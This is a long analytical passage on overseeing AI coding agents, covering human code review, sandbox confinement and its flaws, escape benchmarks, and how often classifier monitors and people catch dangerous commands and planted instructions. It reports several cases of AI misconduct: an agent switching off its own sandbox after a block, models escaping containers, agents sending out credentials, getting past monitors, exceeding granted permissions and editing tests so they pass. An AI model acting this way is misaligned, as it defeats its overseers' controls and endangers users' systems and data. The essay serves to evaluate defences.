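In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) agrees that people can't read everything agents write and shouldn't try, but argues that human judgement is still necessary at both ends of the process. At the start, someone has to choose the problem, the design and the standard of quality. At the end, someone has to decide which checks to trust and whether the evidence is good enough to release the software, and then answer for it if it fails.

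One of Osmani's examples shows why passing checks may not be enough. A company asks an agent to let people log in with their GitHub accounts. The login page has room for only three options, so the agent removes an existing one that customers wanted. The tests can still pass if the agent has updated them to match.

StrongDM could reply that this is a missing scenario, and that a person who writes good scenarios is already using the judgement Osmani wants. The two positions are closer than the slogans suggest, since StrongDM also leaves people to decide what the software is for. They differ over whether anyone should read the code where the automatic checks are weak or a mistake would be serious. Osmani would let a loop run without anyone reading its code if the check is easy to run, runs often and is hard to fake, as with a nightly job that fixes one kind of style error. Osmani wants a person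 to read the code for logins, billing and public interfaces, which would include the shop's reset page and most of what StrongDM makes.

*Building Attractor*, a Hacker News discussion of StrongDM's release, includes an exchange central to this disagreement. One commenter had asked an agent to delete an entry from a hash map, a structure that can find any entry almost immediately. The agent's code searched the whole map instead. It passed its tests but would get slower as the data grew. Another commenter replied that if speed matters, the team should test for speed and still ignore the code. The first asked how anyone would know to require that without having seen the code.

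Once someone has noticed a requirement, a test can enforce it more reliably than a person reading the code can. But reading the code is one of the ways people notice requirements, and a team that stops doing it will have to discover them through hostile testing or user complaints.

In the same discussion, a reader spent a few minutes looking at a few files from CXDB, a system for storing agents' conversations that StrongDM's team had released, with about 32,000 lines of code. The reader reported several likely bugs, including places where the program ignored errors and carried on. Nobody in the discussion confirmed them. Someone who appeared to be on the team replied, promising to send agents to fix the gaps and conceding that human experts could still generally beat the models.

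The strongest report against leaving code unread comes from Dex Horthy, a co-founder of HumanLayer, a company that works on software factories. As Osmani recounts it, Horthy ran a fully automatic factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. The run ended in a serious failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. This is a single case from someone with a product in the field, and better scenarios might have caught the problem earlier. Still, it shows that when the checks fail, a person may have to repair a program nobody understands, a risk that satisfaction scores don't measure.

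Cost also limits who can copy StrongDM. McCarthy said in February that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use had room to improve. Willison calculated that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and found the approach much less interesting at that price. Willison was also struck that a team had chosen to build security software with code that nobody reviews. McCarthy's account includes no satisfaction scores or defect rates to show whether that choice was sound.

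### StrongDM since February

StrongDM doesn't appear to have withdrawn its two rules, but people connected with it now put more emphasis on human approval. In May a member of the team published *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (navan.dev, 2026), which keeps the central idea that an agent must not control the check on its own work. But it prefers to let routine changes go through automatically while risky ones wait for a person's approval.

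The May article also discusses what can go wrong more openly. A check may test the wrong thing, agents may learn to satisfy the check instead of the user, and copies of services may stop matching the real ones. It recommends that every change come with evidence, such as runs showing the bug before the change and its absence afterwards, plus a note of any remaining doubts. Agents must also be free to report that no change is needed, because an agent that can't find a bug may otherwise invent one to fix.

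Delinea, which sells identity and access software, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for companies that run software factories. Before a factory releases software to a live system or changes sensitive settings, a person has to approve the step with a physical key. The product is for customers, so it doesn't show how StrongDM's own team works. The approval also proves only that a particular person agreed to the release, not that anyone had read the code.

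McCarthy has since left to found Diffusion. According to a conference profile on Sched, the company builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". On what appears to be its website, Diffusion promises large organisations clear ownership and risk controls, with people and AI systems working together.

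## Does confinement hold once the agent does useful work?

Defenders of confinement say its limits don't depend on the model's judgement. Critics accept this for an agent in a sealed environment, but point out that a sealed agent can't do much. The agent that builds the web shop's password-reset page has to save files that other programs will read, use tools that other people wrote, and contact at least a few outside addresses. Each requires an opening in the sandbox that an attacker can also try to use.

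Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a task that included sending out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes would have detected nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

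But Anthropic also says that many of its most surprising security failures have involved containment. Defenders treat such failures as bugs that engineers can find and fix. Critics expect similar failures to keep appearing, because fixing one opening doesn't remove the agent's need for it.

### Where the openings come from

A coding agent's files are meant to leave the sandbox. The shop's developer opens the project in an editor, which runs on the developer's own computer with the developer's full access. Some of the project's files control how the editor and its extensions behave, and can start other programs. If a misled agent has changed one of these files, the editor may do something that the sandbox would have blocked. Replacing a container with a microVM wouldn't help, because the agent never leaves the sandbox. A factory that runs on remote machines has a similar problem, since its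 CI/CD system runs code and tests that an agent wrote.

Outside plugins and tools can weaken confinement in a different way. Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant for general office work, originally ran entirely in a virtual machine, along with any MCP servers installed on the user's computer. Anthropic later moved those servers out because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates broke them, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, so the virtual machine no longer confines a hostile server.

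If someone else hosts an MCP server, they can change it after the customer has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory and recommends trying any others on fake data first. Even a server with an honest owner can pass on planted instructions, for example from a GitHub project.

People also grant permissions because the product would be awkward or useless without them. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to reach the model, so its network rules allowed that address. Someone outside the company showed that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on the same service. Anthropic says "The sandbox worked perfectly", but the firewall had checked only where the data was going, not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now checks that each request belongs to the user's own session, and it advises builders to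 treat an allowed address as permission to use everything available there.

Trust prompts are another convenience of this kind. A coding tool asks whether the developer trusts a project folder, and answering yes lets the tool act on the project's settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a project run code in Claude Code before the developer had answered. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer.

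Tight isolation can create demand for new openings in the barrier. Companies' security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic has found mature isolation software such as gVisor dependable, and the part that failed in the upload case was a proxy Anthropic had written itself. This is reassuring about the basic boundary but less so about the platforms described earlier, because GitHub's gateway, Agyn's identity system and Terok's vault are all fairly new custom software, and each has to let some requests through.

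### Flaws in sandboxes, plugins and browsers

Reports from outside researchers suggest these problems are widespread. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* described a six-month investigation in which Ari Marzouk found more than thirty flaws that could leak data or, in some cases, let an attacker run code. Every AI coding tool tested was vulnerable, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

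Pillar Security reported seven more flaws in July 2026, in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the agents stayed inside their sandboxes while trusted programs outside acted on what the agents had written or requested. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes, and OpenAI paid a reward for one of the reports. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but rated them hard to exploit and didn't patch them.

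Pillar objects that an attacker only needs a developer to trust a poisoned repository, and trusting repositories is routine for people who use coding agents. It also argues that an agent can do damage through anything it writes that the host computer later trusts. This seems a better way to judge a sandbox than asking only whether the agent can leave it, but it is much harder because a company would have to know every program that reads the project's files.

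In September, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a plugin flaw common to all four agents and described such flaws as an immediate risk to businesses. The flaw more likely comes from a shared design than from four companies independently making the same coding mistake. If so, one company's patch would protect only its own customers.

The autumn's browser flaws affected five products. Many coding tools now have a built-in browser so the agent can preview web pages or read documentation. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Forever Security found ways for a web page or local file to bypass the limits an ordinary browser would impose. In Cursor an attacker could run code, and in Copilot the browser could display a false address. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop,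 a single file could read the rest of the developer's disk, including passwords and access keys.

Cursor and Copilot had fixes by 29 October, but Codex and VS Code did not. Forever Security had heard nothing from OpenAI since reporting the Codex flaw in July. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports because the developer would first have had to trust the project. However, Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's.

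Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replies that the prompt gives "zero protection to the user", because a coding tool is unusable with an untrusted project and so everyone accepts it. This is probably too strong for a developer who opens a stranger's code once a month, but closer to the truth for a software factory, which opens repositories automatically and may have nobody to read the prompt.

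The Cursor test also showed a more basic weakness, which is that the agent could switch off its own sandbox. After the sandbox blocked the harmful command, the agent switched it off and tried again, although the web page contained no instruction to do so. Such a sandbox works only if the model leaves it on, so it wouldn't count as a limit under de Macedo's definition.

The researchers who found these flaws had reasons to make them sound serious. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is partly advertising, but that the technical details are well documented. The vendors' fixes are stronger evidence that the flaws were real. But a demonstration shows only that an attack is possible, not how often attackers use it or how many developers have lost anything.

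Most of these cases also involve tools on a developer's own computer, where an agent works alongside their editor, browser and saved passwords. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on separate machines with fewer trusted programs. The July and October findings are therefore stronger evidence against running agents on laptops than against a carefully built factory.

### Misconfigured and hardened sandboxes

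An agent that can't get around a sandbox might try to break out of it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can do this. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, put each model in a container and told it to retrieve a short text from the computer outside. They ran the whole experiment inside a virtual machine in case a model succeeded.

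The researchers built a known weakness into each of the benchmark's 18 tasks. Some were simple configuration mistakes, such as giving the container too many privileges. Others were flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs containers. The researchers told the models to escape but did not tell them which weakness to look for.

Large models reliably escaped when the sandbox had a common configuration mistake that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. On medium-difficulty tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40 percent of the time. No model solved the hardest tasks, which the AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

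Those results were soon outdated. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped in at least one of five attempts at every task. All 14 of its failed attempts ended with the sandbox no longer responding. The comparison with earlier models isn't quite fair, because Marchand and colleagues gave the newer ones up to 100 million tokens (units of text) per attempt instead of 2.5 million, though an attacker could also pay for longer attempts.

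The models also found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended, two of which used default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine. The researchers were security specialists building a test of sandbox security, so an ordinary company should expect to make similar mistakes.

None of the 18 tasks uses a fully patched, correctly configured container. The benchmark therefore shows that capable models can exploit bad configurations, but it doesn't measure how much safer a good one is. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary container as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a virtual machine at minimum and restricting the container inside it.

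Reviews of real incidents allow a rough comparison of misconfigured and hardened sandboxes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner built all four tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so the models did not need to break out of a sandbox to reach those systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

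Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in recent internal tests of unreleased models, the company found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. Anthropic did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the sandbox.

This record suggests that configuration mistakes are the more common problem, but hardened isolation can fail too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's 21 July disclosure that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment. The models then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A company can't patch a flaw that nobody knows about, and careful configuration may not help either.

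All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which reward persistence in getting around obstacles. In Anthropic's tests, the models also ran without their usual safeguards. An agent writing a reset page has much less reason to probe its surroundings. However, a factory may run thousands of tasks a week, and an attacker could plant instructions that give an agent a reason to probe.

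### Whether stronger models change the answer

The latest evidence of what models can do comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the network, its hardest so far, in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its last run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

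The conditions favoured the attacker. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A company with alert defenders might have noticed the attack in that time.

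The network test doesn't measure how likely GPT-6.2 Astra is to escape a well-configured microVM, even if a model needs some of the same skills for both. A company network has many computers, accounts and services that must communicate with one another, so an attacker can look for a weakness in any of them. A good sandbox exposes much less. The models in this test also started with some access to the network they were attacking, whereas a confined agent would first have to get out of its sandbox.

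The Institute hadn't planted a route into Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own. A model that can do this seems more likely to find an unknown flaw in a sandbox. An escape would also be more dangerous if the agent could then take over the company's network. This strengthens the case for designs like Agyn's, in which services inside the network also check an agent's identity and permissions.

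Stronger models aren't necessarily more likely to exploit a weakness in their sandbox. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), so the lower figure probably reflects more restraint rather than less skill.

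A more detailed evaluation distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from misusing what is there. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and put something useful for the task just outside, such as a file or password. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 kinds of weakened sandbox, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines. The instructions might stress urgency, but they never included an order or permission to leave the sandbox.

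Mythos 5 used outside resources without a good justification in 25.8 percent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. (These percentages aren't comparable with the 3.1 and 39 percent above, which measure something different.) But the newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. A company that leaves a gap in its sandbox should therefore expect even a well-behaved agent to find it fairly often.

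Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when the prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and had auto mode check their actions. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5.

These improvements complicate the defenders' claim. The sandboxes were weak by design, so only the newer models' own behaviour kept them from misusing the sandboxes. Once a sandbox has a gap, the outcome depends on the model's judgement. A model that resists a tempting shortcut may still take it when an attacker's text tells it to. Anthropic cautions that the results aren't estimates of real-world risk and that these measures can't replace correct configuration and patching.

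Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate set of behavioural audits in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes the model more cautious, the 3.1 percent figure could be too low for ordinary work.

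### What would settle the question

There is still little research on this question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey published in July 2026, lists only six papers on whether agents can break out of their limits or how they behave under attack. Tests that plant a weakness and tell the model to exploit it don't measure how often a platform's default settings fail while agents do normal work, which is what a company choosing a platform needs to know.

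In a better test, independent researchers would install several products as a typical customer would, with the usual editor, extensions and MCP servers. Agents would then work through the same few thousand ordinary requests, some containing planted instructions. The researchers would repeat the test with hardened settings and with common configuration mistakes to measure how much careful configuration helps.

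Tests would also need to continue after each agent had finished. In the July cases, the harm came later, when another program used what the agent had left behind, so a test that ended with the agent's run would miss it. Tests should count completed tasks as well as breaches, because otherwise a sandbox that blocks everything would get the best score.

The number of runs matters because serious failures may be rare. Five attempts per task, as in Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, can reveal that an escape is possible but are too few to show that it is unlikely. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the shop's scenarios, researchers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a breach to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. They would also have to repeat the test regularly because models can improve quickly. Opus 4.5 failed the hardest escape tasks, but Mythos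 Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5's release, solved them.

After its incidents, Anthropic asked the partners that test its models' hacking ability to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. It also asked them to have the model first try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and stop and report if it succeeds. Companies that develop software with AI agents could already run both checks whenever they change the model, tools or network rules.

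If the hardened versions prevented breaches while agents completed about as much work, the defenders would be largely right, and most failures would be due to configuration. The critics would have the better case if breaches continued in the hardened versions, or if preventing them left the agents unable to do much of the work.

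## Do people or models catch planted instructions and dangerous commands?

Supporters of screening expect a person or an action classifier to stop the harmful actions that confinement still allows. In the available tests, classifiers catch far more dangerous commands than ordinary users do. It is much less clear how well classifiers work against an attacker who studies the defence and keeps trying.

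### The study of 1,053 testers

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, it published a direct comparison of people and its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

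The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
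| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6 percent. So if a company already used the classifier, having a person read every prompt would have raised its catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

At their overall catch rate of 13.6 percent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they stopped only 6. Perhaps some commands looked less alarming than others to both people and the model. The result gives little reason to expect a human reviewer to notice what the software overlooks.

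People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. At the request rate in the OpenAI sample from Trębacz and colleagues, a developer would reach the fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50, which could have lowered the later rate.

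### How much the study shows about real users

The study had more than a thousand testers, so a repeat with similar people would probably give a figure between 11 and 16 percent. It is less certain that developers at work behave like the testers, who weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. An engineer at the shop would have a much stronger reason to stop a command that deletes the customer database. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, so the study could either understate or overstate how well human review works.

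Claude Code's real users approve 97 percent of actions but reject 39 percent of plans, so they may pay more attention to an occasional large decision than to dozens of small ones. The 13.6 percent figure describes people working through a stream of prompts. Anthropic didn't test how well an expert would judge a single command with time to think about it.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. If the dangerous commands resembled the examples in the classifier's rules, auto mode had an advantage it wouldn't have against less familiar commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study, which makes the catch rate hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

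The closest available figure comes from Anthropic's March tests, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' own sessions. At that rate, the factory in the earlier example, whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, would have about 40 false alarms a day. The classifier would catch eight or nine of the harmful actions, while a person who performed like the testers would catch one or two.

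### What developers report about their own habits

Independent research also suggests that people give these prompts little attention, though much of it relies on what developers say about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

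Some harmful actions leave no trace in the code. An agent that reads the shop's passwords and sends them elsewhere might still produce a flawless reset page. In the survey, 21 percent of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36 percent did the same for access to the internet or outside tools.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less closely, so the agents that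 do the most on their own may get the least review.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets. Having something concrete to look at may help people judge a request, but careful people may also be more likely to read diffs. The sample was mostly American and recruited online, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

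Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely they checked an agent depended on the task's importance, the time available and their trust in the agent, among other things. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue more than lasting preference. That is a reason to be wary of products that turn a few approvals into a standing rule.

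*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a similar weakness in standing rules in an experiment with 113 participants, who all supervised the same simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved every action, some let a model handle part of the supervision, and some wrote rules in advance. The model referred all seven actions that went beyond the agent's task to the participant, along with three of the eleven that the task required.

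But referring an action to a person helps only if the person then refuses it. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions, and the rules they wrote blocked fewer than either of the other arrangements did. Auto mode also prompts the user after repeated blocks, so it could have the same weakness. Its users see far fewer prompts, which should help them stay alert, but even the fresh testers in Anthropic's study approved about five in six dangerous commands.

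### Harm in flagged sessions

For its second comparison, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The users had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

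This avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If, for example, its systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

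Anthropic also describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In another, it was about to shut down jobs that were training models on hundreds of processors. In the third, it tried to get full administrative control of a cloud account when the user had asked for permission to read billing records. These examples show the classifier working as designed, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

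### What the classifiers miss

Miss rates depend heavily on which harmful actions a test includes. The table shows the tester study alongside results that Anthropic published in March and results that Trębacz and colleagues published in April.

| Test | Product | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Auto mode | 17% |
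| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Auto mode | 5.7% |
| Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Artificial cases of planted instructions | Codex Auto-review | 0.7% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test for monitors | Codex Auto-review | 3.9% |

The 17 percent figure is probably the most relevant to everyday mistakes because those actions came from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6 percent and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but more than doubled the misses.

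Auto-review's best result, a miss rate of 0.7 percent, covers only planted instructions that lead an agent to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to nearly 10 percent. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer's judgement. On MonitoringBench, they counted a whole run as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, a more forgiving standard than judging each action separately.

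The least favourable result comes from outside both companies. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have blocked in tasks that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. They attribute the gap between this and Anthropic's 17 percent to the different kinds of task, not to an error by Anthropic. Their paper appeared less than two weeks after auto mode's launch, so it doesn't cover later improvements. Still, people often give agents vague requests, and a company can't assume that the classifier will then block actions the user didn't permit.

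Some of those improvements followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

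Part of that gain could have come from tuning the classifier to attacks Anthropic had seen, so Apollo also tested it on a set of attacks that it kept secret. In that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests the changes also work on attacks other than those that prompted them. But Apollo had written the attacks in advance, and neither company describes a further round in which Apollo designed new ones against the improved classifier.

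Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but lists problems that developers of such classifiers still have to solve. One is when a classifier should step in. If it does so when a risky change first appears, it may block work that would never have done harm, but if it waits until the agent runs or publishes the change, it has fewer chances to stop it. Another is how to get a user's informed consent during a task that runs for days. Apollo sells its own monitoring product, so it stands to gain if companies take these problems seriously.

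An agent can also keep looking for a way past a monitor without any attacker's help. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites EvasionBench, a September benchmark of 50 tasks deliberately designed to call for an operation the monitor prohibited. Given three attempts at each task, the most successful model got around the monitor in 88 percent of cases, under only ordinary pressure to finish the work. Auto mode's limit on repeated blocks should reduce the risk, since it gives an agent fewer chances to try again.

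Crosley also describes an OpenAI incident from September in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the contact about 12 minutes after the agent could first have reached the chatbot, and a later review found other outside contact that the system had underrated. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI mainly tightened its network controls, but it also improved its detection.

### Planted instructions in a fixed set of attacks

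The dangerous commands in the tester study were meant to be easy to recognise. An attacker who plants instructions has good reason to make the resulting action look normal, and can keep rewriting the instructions until it does. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure how often such attacks succeed. The company prepared 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. Outside a test, a successful attack could have led to financial fraud or the theft of data or a password.

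None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83 percent) succeeded.

Trajectory Labs also ran the models without these safeguards. On average, only 0.09 percent of attacks on the unprotected Claude models succeeded, or about 2 in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models, so Auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The zero is therefore good evidence that those models resist this set of attacks, but very little evidence of how well the classifier would protect a model that didn't. Without Auto-review, 19.03 percent of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, or 137 of the 720. Auto-review reduced that number by more than two-thirds.

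The comparison between companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the same custom browser tools, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and both companies have released newer models since. The attacks had been tuned to work on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it.

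Willison worries more about planted instructions than about accidental damage, and wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the former problem. Justifying that belief would require a different kind of test.

### Attackers who adapt

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but by the rule of thumb used earlier for the shop's scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.42 percent (3 ÷ 720). That assumes every attempt was independent, and ten runs of the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If each scenario either always works or always fails, there are only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4.2 percent (3 ÷ 72).

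Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the set, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from that set. If 999 of 1,000 possible attacks always failed and one worked 60 percent of the time, a random sample of 72 would miss the working attack about 93 percent of the time. The average success rate across all 1,000 would be 0.06 percent, but an attacker who found the working one would succeed in most attempts. Anyone can practise on their own copy of Claude Code before attacking a target.

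An attacker who can't find a reliable attack can still benefit from repetition. If each attempt succeeded at the 5.83 percent rate that Trajectory Labs measured for Auto-review, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 45 percent chance of at least one success, and fifty would give 95 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is lower if the attacker repeats a text that has already failed and higher if the attacker learns from each failure. The shop might also notice a flood of strange complaints. But an agent that reads public bug reports and web pages all day gives an attacker many opportunities.

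Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting Claude Code, running Opus 5 in that mode, to execute an attacker's code in 60 to 80 percent of a small number of trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. His attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so the result doesn't contradict the zero found there, but it shows why that zero can't be used to estimate the risk from a determined attacker.

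Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase of its reply, auto mode is a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a flaw to fix, and pointed to operating-system isolation and egress control as the real boundary. Anthropic, which makes the best-documented classifier, therefore agrees on this point with people who favour confinement.

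Crosley finds that answer honest, but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That seems fair, because a developer who read the August announcement would have learned that auto mode reduces risk without eliminating it, but could still have concluded that planted instructions were no longer a serious problem.

Anthropic tightened auto mode in early September. It no longer automatically approves certain attempts to get around network limits or reach other customers' systems, unless the company's settings mark them as expected. It also asks before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders. Crosley points out that the release notes don't show whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

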